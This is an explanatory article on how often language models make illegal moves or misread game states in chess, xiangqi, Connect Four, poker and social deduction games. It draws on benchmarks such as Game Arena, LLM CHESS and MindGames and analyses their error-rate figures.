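# Illegal moves and hallucinated game states when language models play games

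## What is an illegal move, and how does a language model play a game?

A language model is a program that continues text. When given a written description of a chess position and asked for a move, it writes one. Researchers have had language models play chess, poker and many other games this way. Some of the moves are illegal, meaning that they break the rules of the game. In chess, a model may move a bishop through a pawn, castle after its king has already moved, or move a knight from a square that has no knight on it. Chess engines, the specialised programs that beat human champions, do not make these errors because they choose from a list of legal moves generated by their own code. A language model has no such list unless someone supplies it.

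Illegal moves are interesting partly because a game's rules settle whether a move is legal. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, describe a platform from Google and its competition site Kaggle on which language models play one another. They prefer games to human and machine judges of model output, which they consider subjective and inconsistent, because wins and losses are facts. Whether a single move is legal is also a fact, and code can check it. The documentation of python-chess, a chess library for Python, includes a one-line test of whether moving from a8 to a1 is legal in the starting position, which returns False. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, had more than 50 models play chess for a related reason. A model that acts on its own must follow the instructions of its task before its skill at the task can matter, and a chess game tests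 whether it does so at every turn.

### Game state and legal moves

The game state is all the information needed to determine what the rules allow next. In chess, that means the piece on each square, whose turn it is, and a few facts that the board doesn't show. One is the right to castle, or move the king and rook together, which a player loses permanently once the king moves. Another is the right to capture en passant, which lets a pawn take an enemy pawn that has advanced two squares as though it had advanced only one, but only on the next move.

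A legal move is one that the rules allow in the current game state. An illegal move is a readable move that they forbid. In chess, the rules are the Laws of Chess of FIDE, the international federation. A player must know more than how each piece moves to apply them, because no move may leave the player's own king under attack. For example, a bishop move that is legal in one position is illegal in another if it exposes the bishop's own king to attack. If *s* is the game state and L(*s*) is the set of moves legal in it, then a move *m* is illegal when it is not in L(*s*).

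In other games, too, whether a move is legal can depend on earlier moves. In the version of Werewolf (a party game of secret roles) that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use, the Doctor may not protect the same player two nights in a row, so the game state has to include last night's choice. In poker, the state has to include the bets so far, because a player who faces a bet cannot check (pass without paying). Unlike in chess, each player in poker and Werewolf sees only part of the state, while the software that runs the game holds all of it.

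### How text becomes a move

Researchers call that software the harness. It describes the game state to the model in words or symbols, extracts a move from the reply, and checks the move against the rules. If the move is legal, the harness updates the state, which the model cannot change directly. In the chess harness of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, the model receives the position, the moves so far, and its colour, but no list of legal moves. The prompt instructs it to choose its strongest move, which must be legal, to reason step by step, and to finish with the words "Final Answer" and the move. The harness accepts moves with small notation errors, such as a missing sign for check.

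In Kolasani and colleagues' harness, the model chooses among three commands: `get_current_board` returns a drawing of the board, `get_legal_moves` returns the moves available, and `make_move`, followed by a move, plays that move. The harness finds the command in the model's reply by simple string matching. Each turn starts a new conversation with no record of earlier moves, so the model has to get the position from what the harness shows it that turn.

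The model itself has no separate component that stores a board and enforces the rules. It works on tokens, short chunks of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a single chess move may take several. From the tokens so far, the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

```
p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)
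```

A sampling program draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next token until the reply is complete. The temperature, T, sets how strongly the draw favours the top-scoring tokens. Kolasani and colleagues used T = 0.3 for most models that accept a temperature setting. Suppose that at T = 1 a token leading to a legal move has a probability of 90% and one leading to an illegal move has 10%. At T = 0.3, the probability of the illegal one falls to about 0.07%. It stays above zero because the exponential of a score is always positive. If the illegal token has the higher score, a low temperature makes the error nearly certain.

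Much of a model's output may come before the move. A reasoning model, one trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, can write thousands of tokens in a turn. Kolasani and colleagues counted an average of 5,695 tokens per move for OpenAI's o4-mini at its high setting. The older GPT-4 Turbo averaged about 6, enough for little more than the command.

### Writing down a position

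Here is a chess position after two moves by each side, with White to play. Capital letters are White's pieces and lowercase letters are Black's (K king, Q queen, R rook, B bishop, N knight, P pawn).

```
r n b q k b n r  8
p p p . . p p p  7
. . . . p . . .  6
. . . p P . . .  5
. . . . . . . .  4
. . . . . . . .  3
P P P P . P P P  2
R N B Q K B N R  1
a b c d e f g h
```

FEN, a one-line text code for a full chess position, packs it like this:

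```
rnbqkbnr/ppp2ppp/4p3/3pP3/8/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq d6 0 3
```

The first field goes down the board row by row, with digits for runs of empty squares. After it come `w` for White to move, `KQkq` for the castling rights that remain (here all four), and `d6`, the square that Black's pawn has just jumped over. The last two numbers count the half-moves since a capture or pawn move and give the number of the coming move. PGN, the usual text record of a game, instead lists the moves from the start:

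```
1. e4 e6 2. e5 d5
```

White can now capture en passant. UCI notation gives the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, so the move is `e5d6`. In SAN, the notation used in chess books, it is `exd6`, which means the pawn on the e-file captures on d6. Bringing out the king's knight is `g1f3` in UCI and `Nf3` in SAN. Software needs the current position to read SAN, because `Nf3` does not give the knight's starting square. For example, python-chess uses its board to determine that Black's `Nc6` means `b8c6`. UCI does not name the moving piece, so `f3g5` is a well-formed move even when f3 is empty.

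The drawing omits some of the information that determines which moves are legal. The same picture arises after 1. e3 e6 2. e4 d6 3. e5 d5, but there `exd6` is illegal because Black's pawn reached d5 in two single steps. FEN marks the difference with a dash where the first position has `d6`. A plain drawing also doesn't show whether a king has moved and come back, or whose turn it is. The drawn board used by Kolasani and colleagues lacks castling and en passant rights, which does no harm while the model can ask for the legal moves. When they removed the command for listing legal moves in one experiment, they replaced the drawing with FEN.

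FEN leaves out less, but it does not record earlier positions, so it cannot be used to settle a claim to a draw by repetition. A PGN record contains the whole history, including castling and en passant rights, but the reader has to replay the game to find out where the pieces are. In one sample prompt from Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, only four pieces remain on the board. FEN gives their squares directly, while a player with only the move record would have to apply 107 half-moves to locate them. The prompt contains both formats because some early models had trouble with FEN but handled the move record well.

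### Four ways to go wrong

A model playing White in the position above could fail in four quite different ways.

The model could write only that White should develop quickly and fight for the centre. This is an unreadable reply, because the harness can't extract a move from it to test against the rules.

The model could write "my pawn on e5 takes the pawn on e6" and submit `e5e6`. Both pawns really are on those squares, but the model has misapplied the rule that pawns capture only diagonally, so the move is illegal.

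A model could write "my knight on f3 jumps to g5" and submit `f3g5`. A knight on f3 can move to g5, but White's knight is still on g1, so the move is legal only on the board the model describes. This is a hallucinated game state. The model reasons from a state *s′* when the real state is *s*, and its move is in L(*s′*) but not in L(*s*). Such an error does not always lead to an illegal move. A model that makes the same mistake about the knight might move a pawn from d2 to d4, which is legal on both boards, and the harness would accept it.

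Or it could play `f1a6`, a perfectly legal bishop move to a square where Black's pawn on b7 takes the bishop for nothing. No check of the rules will catch this, and grading it calls for an estimate. Kolasani and colleagues take theirs from Stockfish, a strong chess engine, which values a position in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). They convert the value *c* into a chance of winning with a formula from the chess site Lichess:

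```
Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × c)) − 1)
```

A move is a blunder if it lowers this figure by at least 30 points, a mistake if it lowers it by at least 20, and an inaccuracy if it lowers it by at least 10. If the game was level and a bishop is worth the traditional three pawns, `f1a6` lowers *c* from 0 to −300 and the winning chance from 50% to about 25%, which makes it a mistake. These labels can change with the engine's settings, as Kolasani and colleagues acknowledge, but whether a move is legal doesn't depend on the engine.

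Benchmarks usually count bad but legal moves separately, but they often combine the other three failures. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues count a "rethink" whenever a reply is illegal or badly formatted, so one number covers all three. Kolasani and colleagues log unreadable replies ("wrong actions") separately from illegal moves ("wrong moves"). Their commands let the model ask for the board or the legal moves, so they also have a category for when it keeps asking and never plays a move. But their "wrong moves" still include both misapplied rules and hallucinated states.

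A harness probably can't determine from an illegal move alone whether the model had the position wrong or misapplied a rule. In one error message that Kolasani and colleagues reproduce, Black tries to move a pawn diagonally from d5 to e4, an empty square, when White has only a king on b2 and a pawn on a2. The model may have wrongly placed a white piece on e4, or it may have had the square correctly empty but misapplied the rule that pawns move diagonally only to capture. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues often saw a similarly ambiguous error, in which a model in check proposes a move that leaves its king in check. The model may have failed to account for the attacking piece or for the rule that a player must get out of check.

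### One failed turn

The appendix to LLM CHESS reproduces the harness's messages, which let a reader follow a turn that goes wrong. The harness first sends the model the prompt "You are a professional chess player and you play as black", along with a list of the three commands and a request to choose one. In the appendix's example of a smooth turn, the model requests the board, requests the legal moves, and plays `e7e5`. The turn then passes to the opponent.

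In the failed case the game has reached move 25, and this is the board:

```
r . b q k . . r  8
p p p p . p p p  7
. N . . n . P .  6
. . . . p K b .  5
. . . . . . . .  4
P . . . . Q . N  3
. P P P P . R .  2
R . B . . B . .  1
a b c d e f g h
```

In most of these games, the opponent is a random player that picks any legal move with equal chance, which would fit the position of White's king on f5. The model submits `b6c5`. The harness recognises the command and can read the move because it is well-formed UCI. But the move is illegal, so the harness replies "Failed to make move: illegal uci: 'b6c5'" and adds the position drawn above in FEN. The fields after the pieces show that it is Black's turn and that only Black may still castle.

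The move `b6c5` is illegal because the piece on b6 is White's knight, which Black may not move, and knights can't move one square diagonally. It would be an ordinary move for a black bishop or queen on b6, so a hallucinated game state seems more likely here than a misapplied rule. Capturing the knight with the pawn on a7 or c7 would have been a good move.

After an illegal move, the harness sends the FEN, so the model now has the full position, including castling rights, even if it never asked for the board. The position has not changed and it is still Black's turn. The model can try again, but only a limited number of times before the harness scores the game as a loss. If the reply had contained no command, the harness would instead have sent a message repeating the three commands and the required format.

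## How often do language models make illegal moves in chess?

Published rates differ widely, partly because some researchers measure illegal moves per move and others per game. A low rate per move can be a high rate per game.

### From moves to games

Suppose that each of a model's moves is illegal with probability *p*, whatever happened earlier in the game. The chance that one move is legal is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* of its moves are legal is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. In all other cases, the game contains at least one illegal move:

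```
P(at least one illegal move in a game) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each move independently has a 1% chance of being illegal, a model that makes 40 moves in a game has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.99^40) of making at least one illegal move. To get through 99% of its 40-move games without one, it would have to make no more than about one illegal move in 4,000.

| Illegal moves | Games affected, 20 moves | Games affected, 40 moves | Games affected, 100 moves |
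|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| 1% | 18% | 33% | 63% |
| 5% | 64% | 87% | 99% |

The table also shows how much the length of the game matters, so a per-game rate of illegal moves partly measures how quickly a model can win. In LLM CHESS, Kolasani and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting, beat a random player in 40 half-moves on average, or about 20 moves of its own. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o rarely gave checkmate, and its games averaged 195 half-moves, close to the limit of 200. If both models made illegal moves on 1% of their turns, o3 would make at least one in 18% of its games and GPT-4o in about 62%.

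The formula assumes that errors are independent, and they probably aren't. For example, four illegal moves in ten games of 40 moves are a rate of 1%, for which the formula gives about three games with an error. If the model misread the position in one game and made all four errors there, only one game is affected. The formula is still good enough for a rough conversion. A model that has misread a position may also fail again when it retries, so one difficult move can use up several retries, and the number of retries can be higher than the number of affected moves.

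### Playing without a list of legal moves

The most useful recent counts come from Game Arena, where Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had 11 models play one another at chess. Each pair played 40 games, 20 with each colour, for a total of 2,200 games, and each model played 400. The models came from five laboratories and were among the strongest available in February 2026. They received no list of legal moves and no explanation when the harness rejected a reply. A model had three retries per turn and lost the game if the last one failed.

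| Models | Retries per game | Replies rejected, if a game has 40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | below 0.2 | below 0.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | typically well below 1 | typically well below 2.4% |
| o3, Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | about 0.5 to 1.7 | about 1% to 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | above 5, often above 10 | above 11%, often above 20% |

The last column estimates the share of the model's replies that the harness rejected, assuming the model makes 40 moves per game. For example, if a model needs ten retries, it gives 50 replies and a fifth of them are rejected. Some replies were rejected because they were badly formatted, so these percentages are upper limits on the rate of illegal moves.

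The top and bottom rows differ greatly. The two Gemini models averaged fewer than 0.2 retries per game, so they played at least four games in five without one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 needed several in a typical game. All of these models were on sale at the same time, so a claim about how often language models make illegal moves means little unless it names the model.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues give the averages per game in their text but per turn in the caption of the chart that shows them. The text must be right, because a model has at most three retries in a turn and so could not average more than five per turn.

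Models that made few errors also tended to win, but ranking them by errors doesn't give exactly the same order as ranking them by results. GPT-5.2 needed fewer retries than o3 but was rated slightly lower, although their ratings' margins of error overlap. The number of retries also varied considerably between opponents and was closely related to their strength. A strong opponent presumably gives check more often, and the choice of opponent also affects how long the game lasts. The same model could therefore have a different error rate against different opponents.

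### When in the game the errors come

Errors were rare in the opening. In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half. For example, if a 40-move game has ten retries and two of them come in the first 20 moves, the harness rejects 2 of 22 replies (9%) in the first half and 8 of 28 (29%) in the second. A single rate for the whole game does not show this difference, and a test that stopped after 15 moves would make the weaker models look much more reliable than they are.

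Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that models have memorised the standard openings and make more mistakes as positions become more complex. In the first version of their tournament, the models always played the Sicilian Defence, so the researchers ran a second version in which each game began from one of 20 popular openings, with one move already made by each side. Retries again came mostly in the middlegame and endgame. This is only a weak test of memorisation, though, because the models' training data probably includes many games with each of the 20 openings.

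Losing positions may be a second reason for the late errors. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues evaluated the games with Stockfish, the weaker models' chances of winning were about level at first and then fell steadily from the middlegame on. A player who is losing tends to face more checks and threats to the king, and in such positions many natural-looking moves are illegal. The frequent failures to get out of check fit this explanation. If so, a model could avoid some illegal moves simply by playing better.

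### Games lost to illegal moves

Under these rules, a model loses a game after four failed attempts in a row. If attempts failed independently, this would be uncommon even for a model that often tries illegal moves. With a 20% chance of an illegal move on each attempt, a model would fail four times in a row on 0.16% of its turns, or at least once in about 6% of 40-move games.

Forfeits were far more common in August 2025, when Kaggle opened its Game Arena with a knockout tournament of eight models under the same rule of four attempts. *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (Pinhata, 2025), a Chess.com article, describes the four quarterfinals, which all ended 4–0. Kimi K2 forfeited every game against o3, and none lasted more than eight moves. DeepSeek R1 lost to o4-mini, which gave checkmate in two of their four games. The match between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 was the only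 one in which more games ended in checkmate than in a forfeit. If every game ended in one of these two ways, at least eight of the sixteen were forfeits.

Kimi K2's results also show that the assumption of independence can fail badly. If errors were equally likely on every move, about two in three of its attempts would have to be illegal for an even chance of four such quick forfeits in four games. But according to Pinhata, Kimi K2 played good moves easily while it followed known opening theory and went wrong soon after leaving it. Its errors were clustered on the turn that lost each game.

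*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) attributes 78% of the losses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, in "the recent Kaggle GameArena chess competition" to illegal moves. Lou and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, which designed the tournament with Kaggle, but they don't give the number of games and refer only to Game Arena's general page. The figure can't describe the August knockout alone, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was eliminated there after losing all four games of its quarterfinal against Grok 4, and no share of four losses comes to 78%. The smallest number of losses that gives 78% is nine, with seven through illegal moves. Lou and colleagues must have used a larger set of games, which they don't identify, so the figure is best treated as their own report. The knockout results also suggest that illegal moves caused many of the model's losses, since by Pinhata's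 account at least two of the four were probably forfeits.

Unlike the other rates in this section, the 78% is a share of the model's losses, not of all its games or moves. A model can have a higher share than another and still forfeit less often. Suppose one model loses 20 games out of 100, 16 of them by forfeit for illegal moves, and another loses 80, 40 of them by forfeit. Illegal moves account for 80% of the first model's losses and 50% of the second's, but the second model forfeits two and a half times as often.

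Google's small models seem to have improved quickly. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, from the next generation of the same line, was one of the two models with fewer than 0.2 retries per game in the early 2026 tests.

### Playing with legal moves on request

The models in Kolasani and colleagues' benchmark had an easier task, since they could ask for the legal moves at any time. Each model played at least 30 games as Black against a random player. Kolasani and colleagues chose this opponent to find out whether a model could get through a game at all, with chess skill mattering as little as possible. A game ended as a draw after 100 moves by each side. Within a single turn, a model lost if it gave three failed replies, or if it used up ten exchanges with the harness without playing a move. Kolasani and colleagues call both of these instruction-following errors. Averaged over models, the games ended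 as follows:

| End of the game | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following error | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| Draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Checkmate by the model | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Checkmate by the random player | 0.0% | 2.8% |

Nearly all of the models' losses to the random player resulted from their own errors rather than from its play. Models without reasoning training lost this way three times as often as reasoning models.

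The 71.9% and 24.4% are often larger than the share of games lost to illegal moves, because they also include unreadable replies and cases where the model used up its exchanges without making a move. The difference is considerable for some models. GPT-4.1 Mini lost 26% of its games by using up its ten exchanges and only 4% through failed replies, while Claude 3 Haiku lost 90% of its games by using up its exchanges.

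The published averages also almost certainly cover more models than Kolasani and colleagues state. They present the averages as covering the 44 models that won or drew at least one game against the random player, but the results they list for these models average about 41% for the 29 without reasoning training and about 9% for the 15 reasoning models. Adding another 35 models, which lost all 30 of their games through instruction-following errors, brings the averages close to the published ones. Many of the 35 were small or old, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat. About half the models behind the 71.9% figure therefore could not complete a single game, so it is a poor guide to how the stronger ones perform.

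Even among the 44 models, individual results differ widely from the average. Seven of the 29 models without reasoning training, including GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, never lost a game through an instruction-following error, while six lost at least 90% of their games that way. Ten of the 15 reasoning models never lost a game to such an error, but DeepSeek R1, one of the other five, lost 58% of its games that way. Reasoning training evidently helps, but it's neither necessary nor sufficient for finishing a game under these rules.

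### Illegal moves and unreadable replies, counted separately

Kolasani and colleagues also report errors per 1,000 moves for a set of 76 models. The models averaged about 75 illegal moves and 123 unreadable replies, so illegal moves made up 38% of these errors. An illegal-move rate of 7.5% is high for a test in which models can ask for a list of legal moves. Kolasani and colleagues observed that a model could ask for the list, receive it, and then choose a move that was not on it.

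The formula cannot convert this rate of 7.5% per move, because it is an average over models that differ enormously. Applying the formula would give an illegal move in about 96% of 40-move games. But if half of the models never played illegally and the other half did so on 15% of their moves, the average would still be 7.5%, and only about half of all games would contain an illegal move. The formula needs the rate of a single model, preferably in games of a similar kind.

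Some interrupted games were not the model's fault. Of the 76 models, 54 had at least one game that ended abnormally. On average, too many failed replies caused 65% of these endings, and running out of exchanges caused 14%. The remaining 21% were errors such as timeouts, when a model did not answer within the time limit. Kolasani and colleagues left such games out of the results against the random player, but counted them as losses in a later round against a chess engine. A loss in that round could therefore be due to a slow server rather than a rule violation.

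These numbers aren't directly comparable with Game Arena's. Kolasani and colleagues tested older models. They gave the models access to the legal moves, which should lower the number of illegal moves, but they also required them to use three commands correctly, which created new ways to fail, and allowed one fewer attempt. Their opponent played at random, so the positions often looked nothing like those in ordinary chess games. Such unfamiliar positions would make the task harder if models depend on having seen similar ones before, as the pattern of late errors suggests they might.

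### An early exception

In 2023 and 2024, Nicholas Carlini, Mathieu Acher and a blogger called Dynomight each tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct at chess. Unlike the better-known versions of GPT-3.5, this model continues a text instead of answering in a conversation. When given a game record in PGN, it rarely continued with an illegal move, while chat models often did.

Kolasani and colleagues object that such findings often rest on a few models, the completion of fixed PGN records, or ideal prompts. They tested four chat versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, each of which lost all 30 of its games through failed replies, but they did not test GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct.

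The contrast is large, but the two kinds of test differ in more than the model. Continuing a PGN record is close to what a language model does in training, where it may have seen a great many such records. The chat versions had to choose among commands, got no record of earlier moves, and had to write their moves in UCI. A model could know a good deal about legal chess moves and still fail under those conditions. The early results do show that a language model could play mostly legal chess in 2023 without a list of legal moves or reasoning training, but they don't show how much of that was due to the model and how much to the PGN format.

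### The newest models

Neither of the two main studies covers a model released after February 2026. The newest models that Kolasani and colleagues list date from the spring of 2025, but Saplin, a co-author, has since commented on later ones. In a September 2025 update to his article *Can LLMs Play Chess?*, he writes that recent reasoning models such as GPT-5 play reasonable chess and can even beat an average player on Chess.com. Kolasani and colleagues say on the benchmark's public leaderboard that the more capable reasoning models of 2025 mastered both chess and the test's instructions. Both statements agree with the low retry counts of the best models in Game Arena, but neither gives a rate of illegal moves.

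The leaderboard includes a related measure called Game Duration, the average share of the maximum game length that a model completes. A score of 100% means that no game ended early because of an invented move or command. Because the score measures how far a model gets before it fails, two models with the same score may fail in different numbers of games. DeepSeek R1, for example, scored 62%, although only about 42% of its games ended without an instruction-following error.

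*ChessBench* (2026), which names the chatbot Claude as its author, reports scores for some later models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The scores come from a benchmark's website, and a machine-written summary is too weak a source to rely on for them. They would also be hard to interpret, because the measure it describes multiplies the share of legal moves by the share of games without an illegal move. From the combined score alone, a reader can't tell whether a model made one illegal move in each of many games or many illegal moves in a few.

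## How often does it happen in other board, card and text games?

Language models break the rules of many other games, at published rates from zero to 100%. Much of that spread comes from which models played and how each harness counted errors, so the rates don't reliably show which games are hard.

Few researchers treat the rate of illegal moves as a result in its own right. *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of text games, 74 by the time of publication, that 283 models have played online. It ranks the models by results and notes that results depend on playing skill and on a grasp of the rules and the format. A low rank could mean either weak play or frequent errors. *Game Reasoning Arena* (2025) compares game benchmarks in a table that lists their games and the skills they test but has no column for illegal moves.

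*GameWorld* (2026), which tests models on video games, defines an invalid action rate as the share of a model's proposed actions that fail the software's checks. It separates replies that contain no usable command from commands that the game doesn't allow. But the second group also includes commands with missing or garbled details, which are closer to unreadable replies than to illegal moves.

### Board games, from tic-tac-toe to xiangqi

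Small board games offer few ways to make an illegal move. In Connect Four, where players drop discs into seven columns, a move is illegal only if the column is full or doesn't exist. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions* (2024) describes an early test on Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and Gomoku (five in a row on a large board). A move was invalid if it wasn't in the required format or if it named a square that was occupied or off the board. The software explained the error and prompted the player again, but it disqualified a player who made more than three invalid moves in tic-tac-toe, six in Connect Four or 15 in Gomoku.

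These limits make disqualifications hard to compare across games. A tic-tac-toe player needs at most five moves, so one disqualified after four invalid attempts has failed on at least half of their attempts. On the usual 15-by-15 Gomoku board, a player could be disqualified after failing on only one attempt in eight. GTBench, another suite from 2024, widened the range to ten games, some with information hidden from players.

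Very small models can make many illegal moves even in Connect Four. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) reports that 32% of the Connect Four moves made by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, were illegal in the baseline condition, although it still won 62% of its games. The smaller SmolLM2-360M made no legal moves in Connect Four, and 99% of its Othello moves were illegal. Both models nearly always repeated a move that the software had just rejected, so a single full column could account for many illegal moves. The sample may also be tiny, since Qwen's win rates under different kinds of feedback (62%, 75% and 88%) match five, six and seven wins in eight games.

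About two thirds of the Othello errors break rules that hold in almost any board game. Of the 80 decision points the study lists by type of failure, 31 involved a move to an occupied square and 22 a move off the board. The other 27 involved a move that flipped nothing. Those moves break a rule particular to Othello, which requires each disc to trap and flip at least one opposing disc.

Results for large recent models come from xiangqi, or Chinese chess. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), 12 models each played 357 scored trials with the board in view and 357 with restricted observation. These are the shares of trials that each lost through an invalid action or a missing command:

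| Model | Board in view | Restricted observation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1.1% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 25.5% | 3.4% |
| Median of all 12 | 0.4% | about 22% |

With the board in view, 11 of the 12 models lost at most 2.2% of their trials this way, and six lost none. That fits the low retry counts of the best models in chess. The exception, Qwen 3.7 Max, won more trials than most of the others. It also had fewer of these losses when it saw less of the game, whereas one would expect more if it had been misreading the board. It may have failed to give a command at all, perhaps after an overlong chain of thought, but the published rate doesn't separate such failures from illegal moves.

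### A game invented for the test

A model may have seen thousands of records of chess or Othello in training. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) removes that advantage by testing models on a new strategy game. Two small models, a Llama with 8 billion parameters and a Ministral with 3 billion, answered in free text, and any malformed or illegal answer ended the turn. The Llama's answers were invalid in 2,966 of 3,026 decisions and the Ministral's in 2,983 of 3,032, about 98% for each. Neither model won a game. Before the experiment, the researchers had registered a prediction that between 10% and 50% of answers would be invalid.

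Attempts to train in an already occupied city, which the rules in the prompt forbid, made up 75% of the Llama's invalid moves and 43% of the Ministral's. If all of those attempts had been legal, the invalid rates would have been about 25% and 56%. The errors were probably not independent, because a failed attempt ends the turn, the city is presumably still occupied on the next one, and the model can make the same mistake again. A rate of 98% may therefore reflect a few mistakes that each model kept repeating.

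### Poker

In poker, the legal actions depend on the players' remaining chips and the betting so far. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had ten models play 900,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. As in their chess test, the prompt did not list the legal actions, so a model had to work out whether it could check and how much it could raise.

They publish no rate of illegal actions for poker or Werewolf. The rate can't be worked out from the poker results, because after two illegal actions in a row the harness checks or folds for the model. When the harness folds, the model loses its chips in the pot, and the final winnings look the same as if it had folded deliberately. Illegal moves are therefore harder to detect from the results in poker than in chess, where the same failure would lose the whole game after four attempts.

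### Four games at one competition

The largest set of counts outside chess comes from MindGames, a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning. Teams submitted agents, meaning a language model together with whatever prompts, memory or code they had built around it. *MINDGAMES* (2026), by the organisers and participants, covers 944 agents from 76 teams and 29,571 games on TextArena's software. There were four games:

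- In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide a fixed number of troops among three battlefields. An allocation is illegal if it exceeds the total.
- In Codenames, two teams try to find their own words among 25 on a table. Each team's spymaster knows which words belong to whom and gives a one-word clue, which may not contain any word on the table.
- In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, three players talk and then each choose whether to cooperate with or betray each of the others, over several rounds.
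- In Secret Mafia, a relative of Werewolf, two of six players secretly belong to the mafia and eliminate the others at night, while everyone votes by day.

In the final stage, half of all Secret Mafia games contained at least one error. The organisers also classify the failures as unparseable output or readable but illegal actions, and multiplying the two figures gives a rough rate for illegal moves alone:

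| Game | Games in final stage | Games with an error | Share of these that were illegal moves | Games with an illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Mafia | 882 | 50.3% | 20.3% | about 10% |
| Codenames | 879 | 38.6% | 100% | 38.6% |
| Colonel Blotto | 1,491 | 8.5% | 10.4% | about 1% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1,012 | 0% | none recorded | unknown |

Separating illegal moves from other errors changes the order of the games. Secret Mafia has the most errors, but Codenames has by far the most illegal moves. The organisers attribute the errors in Secret Mafia to agents that acted on an outdated picture of the game. That explanation fits poorly with their own classification, in which four fifths of the failures were replies that the software could not parse. It also fits poorly with the timing, because the leading agents' games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, against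 a normal length of eight to 12, so the agents had little history to track.

The zero for the prisoner's dilemma is an artefact, because the software silently replaces any invalid choice with "cooperate". The Codenames figure also undercounts errors, because it includes only illegal clues and not invalid guesses. In one published log, a player on the red team "did not provide a valid guess", and the team lost its turn.

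A few agents caused a large part of the errors. In Colonel Blotto, one agent forfeited 77 of its 79 games, which accounted for about 60% of the errors recorded in that game. Without its games, the error rate would fall from 8.5% to about 3.4%. The three leading agents forfeited none of their 446 games. In Secret Mafia, one agent made errors in 111 of its 132 games. The winner of the small-model division made errors in only four of its 130 games, but other players made errors in 129 of them.

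These rates count games in which any player makes an error, so they also rise with the number of players. If each of six players independently makes an error in 11% of games, about half of all games contain at least one. In Codenames, only the two spymasters give clues, so a rate of 38.6% works out to about 22% for each of them.

Errors became rarer between the open first stage and the final, falling from 77.9% to 50.3% of games in Secret Mafia, from 16.5% to 8.5% in Colonel Blotto and from 85.4% to 38.6% in Codenames. Teams may well have improved their agents, but the number of agents in Codenames also fell from 177 to 52, and if the weakest ones dropped out, the error rate would have fallen even if no agent improved. The 85.4% is also slightly inflated because it includes 200 games that merely reached the turn limit.

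### Why conversation games differ

Models have fewer chances to make an illegal move in Werewolf or Secret Mafia than in chess, where every reply should contain a move and nearly every conceivable move is illegal at any given moment. Most replies in Werewolf and Secret Mafia are speech, and the rules permit almost any sentence. A model can still choose the wrong target, act at the wrong time, or make a false statement. Lou and colleagues left out nine such games when they wrote code to check moves in 145 TextArena games and variants.

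Choosing a forbidden target is among the easiest errors to check. In a published Secret Mafia log, Player 5 learns that Player 2 is also in the mafia, and the night prompt lists players 0, 1, 3 and 4 as the valid targets. A vote to eliminate Player 2 or Player 5 would be illegal. In the final stage, the organisers counted 45 attempts by agents to protect a player who was already out of the game. The Werewolf rules of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also forbid the Doctor from choosing itself.

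The software prompts only players who are due to act, so acting out of turn means giving the wrong kind of action for that turn. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma has a turn for free conversation and then a turn for decisions, in which a player must submit a choice such as `[1 defect]`. If a player is still negotiating in the second turn, the software enters "cooperate" for it, which looks like trust to the other players.

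Statements that contradict the recorded events are the hardest to count. In Werewolf, the moderator tells the survivors the role of each eliminated player. If a survivor then argues that a dead Villager was a Werewolf, the statement is false and may be a sign of a hallucinated game state, but no rule forbids it and the harness passes it on. A program that compared every sentence with the record would not solve the problem, because it would also flag a Werewolf who claims to be the Seer, the role that can investigate other players, and that lie may be good play.

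Each Werewolf reply has a public part and a private reasoning part that the other players never see. A false claim about past events in the private part deceives nobody, so it is much better evidence than a public one that the model has the state wrong. Models can also fail by revealing the truth. Guertler and colleagues saw some reasoning models disclose their own cards or roles during play, which is legal but can lose the game.

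### What makes a game error-prone?

The number of legal moves explains little about how often models make illegal ones. A Codenames spymaster can give any word as a clue except the 25 on the table and words that contain them, yet illegal clues ended more than a third of the games. SmolLM2-360M never made a legal move in Connect Four, even though a column picked at random is usually legal.

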